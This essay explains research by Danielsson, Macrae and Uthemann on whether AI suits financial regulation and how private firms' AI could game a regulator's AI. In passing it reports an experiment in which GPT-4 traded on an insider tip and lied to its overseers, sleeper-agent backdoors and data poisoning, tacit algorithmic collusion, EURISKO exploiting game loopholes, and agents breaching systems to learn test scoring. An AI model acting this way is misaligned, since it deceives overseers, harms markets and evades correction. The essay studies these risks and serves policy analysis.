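# Danielsson and Uthemann on private AI gaming the AI of financial regulators

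## The authors, their papers and the two kinds of financial regulation

Financial regulation is the rules and supervision that governments use to try to keep banks, insurers, investment funds and markets solvent and honest. Firms have adopted artificial intelligence (AI) quickly, and the authorities more slowly. Three economists, Jon Danielsson, Robert Macrae and Andreas Uthemann, have argued since 2017 that whether an AI could do the authorities' work depends on the task. They think an AI can check whether a bank follows the rules, but that an AI in charge of the stability of the whole financial system would be open to gaming by the firms it oversees, which have their own AI. They also expect it to fail in a crisis unlike anything in its data, and they think serious crises are nearly always like that.

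The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) at the London School of Economics lists Danielsson as one of its two directors and as Reader in Finance at the school. Some of the papers use the Icelandic spelling of his name, Jón Daníelsson. The centre lists Uthemann as a principal researcher at the Bank of Canada and a research affiliate of the centre. Macrae wrote the earlier papers from the same centre. Because Uthemann works for a central bank, the authors attach a disclaimer to their papers that the opinions are their own and not necessarily the Bank of Canada's.

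Most of what follows is reasoning from economic theory. The 2022 paper, which contains the core of the argument, has no formal model or original data. It relies on past crises and other people's experiments.

### The papers

Danielsson made this argument before ChatGPT existed, in a November 2017 column for VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy. He granted that AI suits day-to-day supervision, gave four reasons why it might make crises worse, and predicted "lower volatility but fatter tails", meaning calmer ordinary days and worse extreme ones. The same month, Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2017) gave the reasoning more fully in *Artificial intelligence, financial risk management and systemic risk*. They based the argument on the difference between risks that come from outside the financial system and risks that its members create.

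That paper went through almost four years of revision. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann, 2022), published in the Journal of Banking and Finance, organised the case around three conceptual problems: how people respond to an AI's decisions, the scarcity of data on crises, and the difficulty of writing down an objective for events nobody has foreseen.

Danielsson and Uthemann wrote the next papers without Macrae. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023, revised June 2024), they added six criteria for judging which official tasks suit AI, and warned that AI would spread through the authorities by stealth, whatever policy the leadership announced, because it is cheap and performs well. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024) contains a formal model, in which investors must decide whether to run or stay,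 and proposals for the authorities. The Journal of Financial Stability published it in 2025, and it is still the latest research paper on AI in Danielsson's own list, Risk Research's *Research Papers*.

The newer pieces are shorter and written for practitioners. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) wrote a policy brief for central banks in May 2025 that treats AI as both a threat and a source of new tools. Their September note for the Systemic Risk Centre is about supervisors who cannot match the speed of private firms. In the December talk *AI and financial stability*, Daníelsson (2025) told researchers on banking supervision that AI nobody can fully explain is inevitable, and that the authorities should stop demanding full explanations and put their effort elsewhere. The most recent piece is *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of teaching slides from August 2026. The fixed rulebook had made day-to-day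 supervision look suitable for AI, but Danielsson (2026) now describes that rulebook as "an unusually good target" for the AI of private firms.

### Two kinds of regulation

The case depends on a distinction regulators make between microprudential and macroprudential regulation. Microprudential regulation covers the day-to-day risks and conduct of individual firms, including fraud, consumer protection and the losses a trading desk may run. Macroprudential regulation covers the financial system as a whole and is meant to prevent crises and contain those that happen. Daníelsson and colleagues call an AI that does microprudential work a micro AI and one that does macroprudential work a macro AI. They use both names for private firms too, so a pension fund that guards against a ruinous loss decades away also has a macro problem.

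Card fraud checks, for example, give an AI plenty of data to learn from and quick feedback on its mistakes. A bank handles millions of payments, and enough of them are fraudulent that the patterns repeat. The rules are written down. A single mistake does little harm, and when the software blocks an honest customer, the customer complains within days and somebody corrects the fault.

When a large bank is losing its deposits in a panic, officials have few precedents to guide them. A typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43, according to the International Monetary Fund database that Danielsson and Uthemann use, and past crises occurred in a financial system built differently from the present one. The officials' aims are also unsettled, because they want to stop the panic, spare the taxpayer and avoid encouraging other banks to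 be reckless, and these goals conflict. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that ministers usually take charge at this stage and that the law may have to be set aside, citing Switzerland's handling of Credit Suisse. No one can judge the decision quickly, since a rescue that calms the markets now may encourage the risk-taking behind a crisis twenty years later.

Their six criteria make the contrast more exact. The ratings below are the authors' own judgements, not measurements.

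| Criterion | Fraud checks and compliance | Failure of a large bank, or severe market turmoil |
|---|---|---|
| Data to learn from | Ample | Rare |
| How far the rules change with events | Very little | Fully |
| Objectives | Clear | Complex |
| Authority to decide | Single | Multiple |
| Responsibility when things go wrong | Mostly clear | Often unclear |
| Consequences of mistakes | Small | Severe |

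The failure of a small bank falls in between, with limited data, rules that partly change and moderate consequences. The two kinds of regulation are therefore divided by task, and one authority can easily do both.

Danielsson and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that the two kinds of regulation also differ in whether a supervisor can break the job into pieces. A microprudential supervisor can take one position or one bank at a time, and if each is under control then so, near enough, is the whole. That suits software, and the authors mention a project for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority that was already turning the rulebook into a program able to answer questions about compliance. Financial stability can't be divided this way, because danger tends to gather where apparently unconnected parts of the system meet, and a regulator who makes every part safe separately may even add to the risk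 of the whole. Seeing the weakness in structured credit (bundles of loans that banks had repackaged and sold on) before the 2008 crisis would have required adding up the entire market, which nobody could do.

### AI as an agent with an objective

Danielsson and Uthemann use the term AI more narrowly than is common in everyday speech. They follow the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which defines AI as a program that acts to get the best expected outcome, given objectives that somebody has specified in advance. Such a program needs a structured picture of its environment, the rules it has to follow and a formal statement of its objectives. Machine learning, which extracts statistical patterns from data, usually supplies much of the picture. Machine learning on its own only produces numbers for a human to use, whereas an AI in the authors' sense recommends actions or takes them.

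Economists like this definition because they already describe people and firms this way. In a standard model, a bank maximises its profit within certain limits, and the mathematics still holds if a profit-maximising program replaces the banker. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude in the crises paper that the usual frameworks for studying financial stability also apply to AI, provided one allows for its speed and the strategies it adopts.

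Defining AI as an agent that needs a precise objective is convenient, but it builds part of the later case against a macro AI into the premise, because such an agent will struggle wherever nobody can supply that objective. The definition fits a language model that takes instructions in ordinary prose less neatly than it fits a trading algorithm. Daníelsson remarks in his 2025 talk that generative AI gets most of the attention while other types can matter more in finance. He may well be right, but it remains unclear how far the argument applies to an authority that builds its tools on language models.

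The authors also follow Russell on where such an agent works best. The ideal task has a single decision-maker, known objectives and rules that do not change, and a limited set of possible moves. The agent performs worse the further a task departs from this. Checking for fraud is fairly close to the ideal, while rescuing a bank is far from it in every respect.

### Why past data mislead a regulator

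The scarcity of data is a bigger problem because the few observations often cannot be trusted. The authors use three older ideas from economics to explain why they are unreliable.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in a lecture at the Reserve Bank of Australia in the 1970s. Bank capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, is an example. High capital is ordinarily a sign of a sound bank, so regulators required it, which gave banks a strong incentive to make their capital look high. Danielsson and Uthemann note that before 2008 the capital figures of the institutions that later failed showed no sign of trouble.

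In 1976 Robert Lucas gave a reason for this kind of breakdown, now known as the Lucas critique. People's decisions depend on the policies they live under, so when a policy changes, their past behaviour is a poor guide to the new policy's effects. The usual example is the Phillips curve, a negative correlation between unemployment and inflation. Before the 1970s many economists thought it meant that a government could lower unemployment by accepting somewhat higher inflation. When governments tried, workers and firms changed how they negotiated wages and set prices, the correlation broke down, and inflation rose without a fall in unemployment. Economists then moved to smaller models that represent people's beliefs explicitly.

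An AI that learns from historical data has much the same problem as the forecasters who trusted the Phillips curve. It can learn how banks reacted to past rules, but the data don't show how they would react to a rule that no one has tried. Danielsson and Uthemann add a qualification that the 2022 paper does not make. Governments have now run many policy experiments, and an AI with those in its training data can learn how people respond and should do significantly better than the old statistical models. The critique applies fully only to policies outside that record, though those may be the ones that matter in a severe crisis.

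The third idea is the distinction between exogenous and endogenous risk that Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin drew in 2002. Exogenous risk comes from outside the system. Danielsson and colleagues give the examples of an asteroid that might hit the earth and a lottery, whose odds don't change when someone buys a ticket. Endogenous risk arises from the way market participants respond to one another. For example, when prices fall, lenders ask for more collateral, borrowers sell assets to raise it, the sales push prices down further, and lenders ask for more again. Statistical methods, including AI, handle exogenous risk well because the future resembles past data. They do badly with endogenous risk, the worst of which stays hidden until people come under stress and stop acting independently.

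Almost all financial risk is endogenous to some degree, as the authors concede. Treating it as exogenous does little harm for a single trader whose decisions are too small to move the market. The assumption becomes less realistic as the scale grows from trading desk to bank to financial system, so it misleads the macroprudential authority most.

### The verdict of 2022

At the end of the 2022 paper, Daníelsson and colleagues said they expected AI to do mostly good in microprudential regulation and in risk management inside firms. They thought it would make financial services cheaper, fairer and more robust, and would harm mainly the employees whose jobs it takes over. For macroprudential regulation and equally critical private objectives, they wanted any use of AI to be "heavily scrutinized and rejected if any of these issues become pertinent". The issues are procyclicality (the tendency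 to amplify booms and busts), misplaced trust in the machine, and a control process that can be manipulated.

This is less than a ban, since the authors expected AI to help collect information and model parts of the problem, with humans making the decisions in a crisis. But the condition for rejection is very easy to meet, because by their own account these issues are inherent in the macro task. Read strictly, the test would exclude almost any macro AI with real authority.

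The journal accepted the paper in August 2021, so its judgement that causal understanding and the detection of threats that have yet to cause damage were "well beyond current capabilities" tells a reader little about the systems of 2026. But that was not the authors' only reason for their verdict. They also suspected that the problems would outlast any improvement in the technology, which is a much stronger claim, and they did not prove it. They argued against trying a macro AI first and judging it afterwards, because the longer it stays in charge, the less the humans who would have to take over can understand its picture of the financial system, and the more dangerous it is to switch off.

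## How private AI could game a regulator's AI

In 2022, Daníelsson and colleagues gave three reasons against a macro AI, one of which was that others could manipulate it. They call the general problem optimisation against the system, in which people, firms or their software search for ways around the controls that bind them, intentionally or not. Firms have always done this to human regulators, but Daníelsson and colleagues argue that a macro AI would be at a particular disadvantage. Their argument has five premises.

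1. A macro AI needs precise objectives, which somebody has to fix before it can act.
2. Those objectives make it more transparent than human regulators, who can stay vague about when and how they will step in. Market participants can see more of the points at which the AI acts and can coordinate around them.
3. The AI is rational, so opponents can work out its objectives by dealing with it repeatedly and watching what it does.
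4. An opponent needs only one loophole, while the regulator has to watch the whole system.
5. An opponent can find a loophole by studying the system as it is. To close the loophole, the regulator has to know how opponents will react to the change.

If all five hold, private opponents can predict what a macro AI will do, find a gap with fewer resources than the authority needs, and look for another when the authority closes the first. A better macro AI would not stop them as long as their tools improved too.

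Danielsson and Uthemann illustrate the third premise with self-driving cars. A human driver who has learned that such a car always gives way can take advantage by pushing in front of it. The fifth premise is the Lucas critique again, this time with an adversary. This problem is harder to deal with because each authority holds only part of the data.

The last two premises apply equally to a human regulator, so the argument that an AI would do worse than the officials it replaces depends on the first three. The first depends on whether current AI has fixed objectives, which is disputed.

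### Who the opponents are

Some opponents mean no harm. Before 2008, many institutions bought structured credit that looked safe to each of them, and the danger became visible only once the crisis was under way. A bank that hoards cash in a panic is protecting itself, as its supervisor wants, but when every bank hoards, lending dries up. A macro AI that looked for suspicious conduct would miss this, since no single firm is acting suspiciously.

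Other firms exploit legal gaps for profit. The 2022 paper mentions carry trades, in which investors borrow where interest rates are low and lend where they are high. These trades pay better as more traders join, which attracts still more traders and makes the system less stable. *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) gives a newer example. The leverage ratio limits how much a bank may borrow relative to its capital, but an AI could find derivatives that give the bank the same exposure and that the rule treats differently. Danielsson and Uthemann expect most misuse of AI to come from employees who stay within the law but act against the public interest, and sometimes against their employer's.

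Terrorists, hostile states and criminals demanding a ransom want to cause damage or threaten it. Daníelsson and colleagues think they may be the hardest opponents, because without a profit motive they are difficult to spot early. These attackers try to solve what the authors call the problem of double coincidence, which is hitting the system at its weakest point when it is most vulnerable. For example, an attack on a payment system that might be a nuisance in a quiet week could bring down banks during a bank run that they would otherwise have survived.

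Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, add that an attacker might create a bad moment instead of waiting for one, for instance by engineering a shortage of cash in the markets. They also describe a more direct method, in which an attacker corrupts the AI by feeding misleading data into its training or planting a hidden instruction that changes its answers. They cite a 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on "sleeper agents", language models that behaved normally until they received a special instruction and then gave deceptive answers.

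### One gap among a thousand

The fourth premise is easier to assess with numbers. The ones below are invented and serve only as an illustration.

Suppose a financial system has 1,000 weak points and the regulator's AI has a 99.9% chance of covering each one, independently of the others. The chance that it covers all of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so there is about a 63% chance that at least one is open. To cut that to 1%, the regulator's AI would need a 99.999% chance of covering each point, which means failing a hundred times less often.

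This result depends heavily on the assumption that gaps open independently. If one flaw in the AI opened every gap at once, and nothing else opened any, the average number of open gaps would still be one, but the probability of finding any would be only 0.1%. Shared failures are probably the more realistic assumption for a single AI that does many jobs. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that an authority using one engine across its supervisory work would make systemic mistakes instead of isolated ones. Such failures would suit a hostile state that can wait for years, but would be of little use to a trader looking for a small edge this week.

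The opponent also has to find the gap. Someone who can probe only ten of the 1,000 points before the regulator notices has about a 1% chance of hitting an open one, even if gaps occur independently. Someone who can probe all 1,000 will find any gap that exists, and there is at least one 63% of the time. The size of the regulator's disadvantage therefore depends on how easily opponents can search, and AI makes searching easier. It also helps the regulator search, and the regulator has confidential data and can punish firms caught probing. Danielsson and Uthemann still expect the attackers to gain more, because the computing power needed to watch the whole system grows with its complexity and supervisors have less to spend. This is their judgement, which they don't try to quantify.

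### The regulator, the firm and the firm's AI

Bank supervision was already a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose aims differ and whose actions it can't fully observe. The supervisor wants the bank to avoid risks that would fall on the public. The bank knows more about those risks than the supervisor does, and government guarantees shield it from some of the losses. When a loss occurs, the supervisor finds it hard to tell recklessness from bad luck.

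AI adds a second problem of the same kind, because the bank must now get its own software to do what it wants, and the supervisor can influence that software only through the bank. Danielsson and Uthemann call this a two-sided principal-agent problem. In their note for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), they argue that supervisors can't effectively regulate algorithms that don't respond to fines, lost reputation or clawed-back bonuses.

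That seems too strong. A fine still hurts the bank that chose the software, and the bank can build the expected cost of a fine into the software's objective or stop using the software. But the threat of a fine works only to the extent that the bank can control its AI.

A bank may also prefer limited control over its AI. It could tell the AI to break the law, or knowingly let it do so in pursuit of profit, and later call this an unexpected malfunction. Prosecutors cannot charge an algorithm as they could a rogue trader, and the bank may already have profited. Investigators would have to decide whether to hold the bank, the software vendor, individual executives or the developers responsible, often with a poor audit trail. Danielsson and Uthemann think this gives banks a new way to deny responsibility, at least until the law changes to address it.

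### Experiments on misconduct and collusion

The malfunction excuse is plausible only if AI sometimes breaks rules that its owner told it to follow. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn showed in 2023 that it can. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, act as a stock trader, and told it that insider trading was unacceptable. When they gave it an illegal tip, it traded on the tip and then lied about it to its human overseers. Danielsson and Uthemann cite the experiment in several papers, and remark that many human traders have done the same. The overseers were in the position of the firm's own managers, so the experiment bears on the relation between a firm and its AI.

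The AI systems of several firms could also learn to collude without any agreement, leaving a regulator to face a group with no messages to use as evidence. The 2022 paper relied here on *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which simple learning programs set prices against one another in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps updating its estimate of what each action will earn and, after much trial and error, settles on the best one. They couldn't communicate, yet they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one undercut another, a limited price war followed, and then prices gradually recovered.

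Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, ran the same game. On a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is monopoly, their Q-learning programs reached 0.73 for prices and 0.86 for profits. The programs responded to a rival's price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large, which made undercutting unprofitable.

Financial markets are closer to the regulator's problem, but the results there are less clear. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated traders that are given an asset's value and use Q-learning to decide how aggressively to trade on it. Aggressive trading moves the price against all of them, so they earn more as a group if each holds back. The programs learned to hold back, again without communicating, which left the rest of the market with less liquidity and less informative prices.

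Dou and colleagues found two mechanisms behind this. When there was little random trading and prices were not very efficient, a large price move set off a round of aggressive trading that cut everyone's profits, and the threat of this deterred the programs from trading aggressively the rest of the time. When there was more random trading or prices were more efficient, there was no such threat. Instead, the programs had dropped aggressive strategies after bad luck and never learned that they were profitable, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". They present the work as a proof of concept, and all the trading programs ran the same algorithm with the same settings.

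Tran and Yu tested whether participants in such markets enforce the collusion by punishing cheating. They copied a running market, forced one participant to cheat in the copy, and compared its rival's behaviour with the original. In their main trading market, a Q-learning algorithm that cheated gained 23% of one period's competitive profit, and its rival never reacted. Language models that were prompted but not specially trained also rarely punished cheating. Only one of nine did so in the pricing game, and GPT-5.5 traded at almost exactly the competitive level. These results offer limited reassurance because much stronger models are now available.

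In Danielsson and Uthemann's training experiments, one small language model learned to set prices against a rival that copied its last price, and another learned against a rival that undercut it. When each then played against a copy of itself, both pairs made profits about 96% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. A court could not distinguish the two pairs by their prices and profits, although only the second pair would punish a cheat. The training produced such punishment in just four of nine runs.

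In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, the economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) suggests basing liability on outcomes and reversing the burden of proof. That would remove much of a firm's deniability, because it would be liable for collusive results whatever its AI was doing. It would also make firms liable when their AI had arrived at high prices by accident.

Outside finance, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a security test. The AI evaluation group METR concluded in August 2026 that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. That resembles the third premise, in which an opponent works out how a regulator judges it. But none of these studies shows anyone gaming a regulator's AI. The simulated markets had no regulator, and the AI in the insider-trading experiment lied to people rather than to a regulator's AI.

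### Are human regulators harder to game?

Danielsson and Uthemann give the flattering capital figures that banks reported before 2008 as their example of firms gaming human regulators. In the crises paper, they add the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, which they trace to accounting that recorded government bonds at their historical value. Human supervisors oversaw all these banks, and whatever judgement and vagueness they could use was not enough. Firms can game a fixed written rule whether a human or an AI administers it. A macro AI may be easier to game than a human supervisor, but Danielsson and Uthemann do not compare the two directly.

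A precise objective also doesn't necessarily make an AI transparent, because an authority could keep the objective secret. Opponents would then have to infer it from the AI's behaviour, which takes many observations. A fraud-checking AI, which makes thousands of decisions a day, would provide enough of these, but crises are too rare for an AI that manages them to do the same. The lack of data that handicaps the macro AI would therefore handicap its opponents too, unless they could learn enough from its routine decisions or rent the same engine from the same vendor.

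The 2022 paper also contains some tension. In the section on gaming, the macro AI is more transparent than a human regulator, but in the next section its knowledge of the financial system becomes unintelligible to the humans who run it. Both can be true, since people can often predict a system they cannot explain. But then the AI's opponents are predicting only from its past behaviour, and they will do badly when it meets something new.

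Knowing an opponent's objective also doesn't reveal its next move. Poker players all know that their opponents want to win money. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's poker program, which the 2022 paper mentions as a success, has the same kind of fixed objective, yet it is hard to exploit because it randomizes its play. Finance is much messier than poker because participants come and go and rules change. Still, the example shows that rationality doesn't make an agent predictable when unpredictability helps it achieve its objective.

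### Ambiguity, randomness and blunt rules

Daníelsson and colleagues accept this point, and call random responses the standard defence for an AI that others are trying to game. Human officials provide some randomness without trying, because they interpret rules differently and change over time. But programming randomness into a regulator's AI "can raise thorny legal issues". The paper doesn't specify these issues, but unequal treatment is an obvious one. Few people would object if an authority drew lots to decide which bank to inspect. If it drew lots to decide which bank to rescue, however, it would treat two banks in the same position differently and couldn't give the loser a reason.

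Danielsson and Uthemann also suggest that authorities keep the design of any tests they set for private AI somewhat vague, because firms would tune their systems to pass a known test.

Central banks have long used this sort of vagueness, known as strategic or constructive ambiguity, deliberately leaving it unclear when and how they will act. A bank that can't count on a rescue has more reason to be careful. Daníelsson and colleagues regard such ambiguity as a successful way to discourage recklessness and think a macro AI with fixed objectives would have to give it up.

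Brunnermeier agrees that AI puts the authorities at a disadvantage but draws nearly the opposite lesson about ambiguity. His paper for the central bankers' meeting at Jackson Hole in August 2026 describes a scenario of "asymmetric understanding", in which AI agents have learned how people think from what people have written, but people can't translate the agents' decision rules into human concepts. The market's AI trains on a central bank's speeches, minutes and entire history. The central bank has no comparable view of the market, and Brunnermeier thinks it would remain at a disadvantage even if it used AI tools itself.

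He expects firms to engineer rescues as well as predict them. They could arrange their positions so that the central bank has to lend, even when the real problem is insolvency rather than a temporary shortage of cash. He compares such a trap to move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. The central bank would understand what had happened only afterwards.

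In these conditions, he argues, deliberate vagueness no longer protects anybody, because AI will find any hidden pattern the authority follows. Finely tuned rules are no better, since every detail can be exploited and the authority's opponent understands the game better. He therefore recommends simple, strict rules, accepting that they penalise good and bad risks alike. The only ambiguity he would keep is genuine randomness within limits the authority has announced.

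Both sides thus accept randomness but disagree about whether human vagueness still works. If Brunnermeier is right, the second premise is a much weaker argument against a macro AI, because the market's AI can also predict what human officials will do. That leaves the regulator worse off, but it means that replacing people with software does less harm than the 2022 paper supposed. Danielsson and his co-authors have a good reply on simple rules, though. They expect AI to use derivatives to get around the leverage ratio, which is one of the bluntest rules in banking because it largely ignores how risky a bank's assets are.

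Brunnermeier is deliberately describing a bad scenario, and says that the benefits of AI probably outweigh the risks. In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, Raghuram Rajan doubted that the scenario was the right one. He asked whether the contest is between humans and AI or between humans with AI on both sides, and whether people are any easier to explain or align. He pointed out that differences in how AI systems are designed and trained make them less likely to coordinate. Rajan wanted more experience before central banks change their policies, and noted that finance already has protections, such as capital, collateral and limits on size and borrowing, against counterparties nobody fully understands.

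## Why unprecedented crises and fixed objectives trouble a regulator's AI

A macro AI would struggle even if nobody tried to game it. Daníelsson and colleagues think nobody imagines the worst financial crises beforehand, so nobody can train an AI on them or tell it exactly what to aim for when they happen.

Danielsson and Uthemann call unprecedented crises "unknown unknowns", a phrase of the former US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld. They connect the idea with the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where people can put odds on the possible outcomes, and uncertainty, where they can't. An ordinary fall in share prices is a risk, or known unknown. Investors don't know when one will come, but they expect such falls and can prepare for them. Nobody can give an unknown unknown a probability, because nobody has anticipated it.

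### The crashes of 1987 and 2008

On 19 October 1987 share prices fell by about 23%, the largest one-day crash in history. US losses came to about $600 billion, but they did little lasting harm to markets and almost none to the wider economy. The losses behind the 2008 crisis were smaller. The whole market in subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit, was worth less than $1.2 trillion. If half of the loans had defaulted and lenders had recovered half of that money, they would have lost under $300 billion. Daníelsson and colleagues call this scenario extreme, and actual losses were much smaller, yet the threat of subprime losses was enough to cause a systemic crisis.

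According to Danielsson and Uthemann, the threatened losses exposed connections nobody had known about. Banks had bundled the mortgages into structured credit and kept the safest and riskiest slices, where their risk models were poor. Once borrowers began to default, nobody could tell which banks were in danger, and lenders became wary of all of them. Danielsson and Uthemann find that although the details differ, every crisis has the same three underlying weaknesses: heavy borrowing, a rush for safe assets under stress, and a system too opaque for its members to trust one another.

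The comparison shows that the size of a loss is a poor guide to its danger. It is weaker evidence about unknown unknowns, because the 1987 crash was also a surprise. Danielsson and Uthemann blame that crash on trading programs that sold as prices fell and pushed them down further, an effect nobody had foreseen. Surprise alone therefore doesn't make a crisis systemic. It also matters who bears the losses and how much they have borrowed, which regulators can at least try to measure.

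Danielsson and Uthemann also call it almost axiomatic that crises surprise the authorities, who would otherwise have prevented them. This is partly true by definition, since a prevented crisis never enters the record. The authorities did not see the recorded crises coming, but a better forecaster with the same data might have.

### What no dataset contains

Systemic crises are rare, so they provide little data. At one every 43 years, an official with a forty-year career can expect to see about one. An AI can pool the experience of many countries, but their crises took different forms in different financial systems. Ordinary market data reveal little about how financial institutions will behave in a crisis because, Danielsson and Uthemann suggest, institutions maximise profit on perhaps 999 days out of a thousand and try to survive on the remaining one.

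Regulators also lack access to much of the information, because most data stay inside the firm that produced them. When a firm gives its supervisor data to check compliance, the law may forbid using them for anything else. Authorities are also reluctant to share data with each other, even within one country. This is why nobody could calculate the total size of the structured credit market before 2008. Danielsson and Uthemann acknowledge that mandatory trade reporting has since improved the situation, and they expect AI to help with inconsistent records.

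Even with better access, the supervisor would still have to work out where to look. It faces a nearly infinite number of signals, most of which mean nothing, and usually learns which ones mattered only after the crisis has begun.

The last step concerns reaction functions, which describe how each firm or official would respond to each situation. Policymakers deliberately keep theirs vague, and the people in senior posts change. In the crises paper, Danielsson and Uthemann add that these people don't know what they would do until they see the circumstances. Because those decisions haven't been made yet, no dataset can include them, and a larger neural network can't learn them from the data.

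This is the most persuasive part of the data argument, because more computing power and better data sharing wouldn't solve the problem. Still, an AI may know something about these reactions. Bankers guess at them all the time, from past rescues and from what they know of the people in charge. Danielsson and Uthemann's concession about policies that governments have already tried applies here too, since those include much of the usual response to a crisis, such as guaranteeing banks' debts and injecting capital. The data are most lacking when the authorities do something new.

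### "Keep the system safe"

An authority that put an AI in charge of crisis policy would have to tell it what to achieve. "Keep the system safe" is too vague for a program that ranks outcomes by a formula, and taken literally it might favour a system that hardly lends at all. The authority would have to specify, for example, whether a loss to pensioners counts for more than an equal loss to hedge funds, and how much lending it would give up to make bank failures rarer.

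Human officials couldn't write such a formula either, but they can start with a vague aim and settle the trade-offs when they see who is about to lose what. In a severe crisis, authorities that normally guard their mandates meet with ministers, judges and the affected firms, and share information they had kept confidential. Danielsson and Uthemann cite the legal scholar Katharina Pistor, who found that politicians and courts accept suspending a law that blocks the most effective response. They also think people are good at borrowing ideas from unrelated problems. Their examples are Hjalmar Schacht, who used a squeeze on short sellers to help end Germany's hyperinflation in 1923, and the Swedish central bank, which in 1992 came up with splitting a failing bank into a good bank and a bad one.

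Danielsson and Uthemann illustrate the danger of a literal objective with EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat entered in a naval wargame in the 1980s. It beat its human competitors partly by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could manoeuvre. The organisers changed the rules after each victory, and eventually told Lenat he was no longer welcome. By Lenat's own account, EURISKO had found loopholes that the game's designers had missed, not deep principles of fleet design. A human admiral would know not to sink his own ships routinely, even without a rule against it. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest a financial equivalent, in which an AI that has to forecast the financial system and has some control over it changes the system to make its forecasts come true.

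Danielsson and Uthemann add that ChatGPT gives a sensible answer when asked whether admirals may sink their own ships. But the EURISKO story is well known and was probably in ChatGPT's training data, so the answer is weak evidence of how it would handle a trick nobody has written about.

### How trust spreads

One response would be to keep AI away from the hard decisions, but Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that authorities could stick to this. Managers come to trust an AI that does routine work well and cheaply, and then give it something harder. Daníelsson and colleagues compare this to aircraft landing systems and surgical robots, which people now trust with their lives. In the crises paper, Danielsson and Uthemann describe an AI version of the Peter principle, the idea that organisations promote people until they reach a job they can't do.

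But success in calm times is poor evidence of ability in a crisis. As the authority relies more on its AI, it ends up using it for the decisions where it is least reliable. Danielsson and Uthemann call this wrong-way risk, a term for exposure that grows as the danger grows. Private firms can have the same problem. If an AI sets the collateral for risky trades too low because recent markets have been calm, traders will take larger positions, and the losses will be larger when the calm ends.

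*Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (2025) offers partial support. The financial models in its experiments performed equally well in calm and stressed conditions when the data was clean, but deliberate tampering with the data did more damage under stress.

Confining the AI to advice may not help much. Officials who don't understand how it models the financial system have little basis for overruling it, especially if it offers them one option that looks sensible and another that looks disastrous. Danielsson and Uthemann note that human advisers also present choices this way. The AI may also be hard to switch off. An exchange can halt trading for a few minutes when automated selling gets out of control, but an authority that switches off its main analytical system during a crisis loses the analysis just when it needs it. In his December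 2025 talk, Danielsson added that automation can remove the junior jobs in which future overseers learn the work.

This is a forecast about how organisations behave, and Danielsson and Uthemann's evidence comes from outside regulation. Aviation is a mixed example, because airlines still train pilots to land by hand. An authority could likewise make its staff practise without the AI, though it would have to keep paying for skills that seem unnecessary in most years.

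### The six criteria in a global crisis

Danielsson and Uthemann use six criteria, drawn from these worries, to judge whether a task suits AI. Fraud control does well on all six, while a global systemic crisis does badly on all of them and, on most, worse than even the failure of a large bank. In such a crisis, data are very rare or nonexistent, all the rules may change, and the objectives are complex and conflicting. Several institutions in several countries have to agree, responsibility may be unclear even afterwards, and a mistake can have very severe consequences.

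The criteria come with no weights, which doesn't matter at these extremes but would matter for a case in between, such as the failure of a small bank. They also measure how hard a task is for anyone, since a committee of experts facing a global crisis has the same shortage of precedents and conflicting aims. A bad score is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that people would do better than an AI.

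### Programs that predict crises

Fouliard, Howell and Rey (2021) found in *Answering the Queen* that a program trained on past crises could often predict the next one, which suggests that crises are not unknown unknowns in every respect. The title refers to Queen Elizabeth II, who asked economists in November 2008 why nobody had noticed the crisis approaching. The researchers combined 26 forecasting models, kept adjusting each model's weight according to its record, and tried to identify the three years before a systemic crisis.

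On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, the forecasts scored 0.98 for France, 0.92 for Britain, 0.84 for Germany and 0.77 for Italy. The French version had learned from a property crisis in the early 1990s, and it gave a clear warning of the 2008 crisis at the start of 2005, mainly from credit and housing data. The researchers then used only data in the form available at the time, which excluded most of the credit and housing figures. The French score fell to 0.84, and false alarms appeared in 2014 and 2018.

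Each of these scores depends on one later systemic crisis per country, and the researchers knew what had happened in 2008 when they designed the test. They reply that economists have watched most of the same variables since the 1930s.

Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction*, studied more crises, with 90 in 2,499 annual observations from 17 countries between 1870 and 2016. When they set their models to catch 80% of crises one or two years ahead, the standard statistical method, logistic regression, gave false alarms 31% of the time, compared with 18% for the best machine-learning method.

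That is a large improvement, but crises are so rare that most alarms would still be false. Suppose two years in every 43 come shortly before a crisis. In 1,000 years of observations, the better model would correctly flag about 37 of the 47 pre-crisis years and wrongly flag about 172 other years. Only 18% of its alarms would be right, compared with 11% for logistic regression. An authority might require a modest increase in bank capital on those odds, but it would hardly close a bank.

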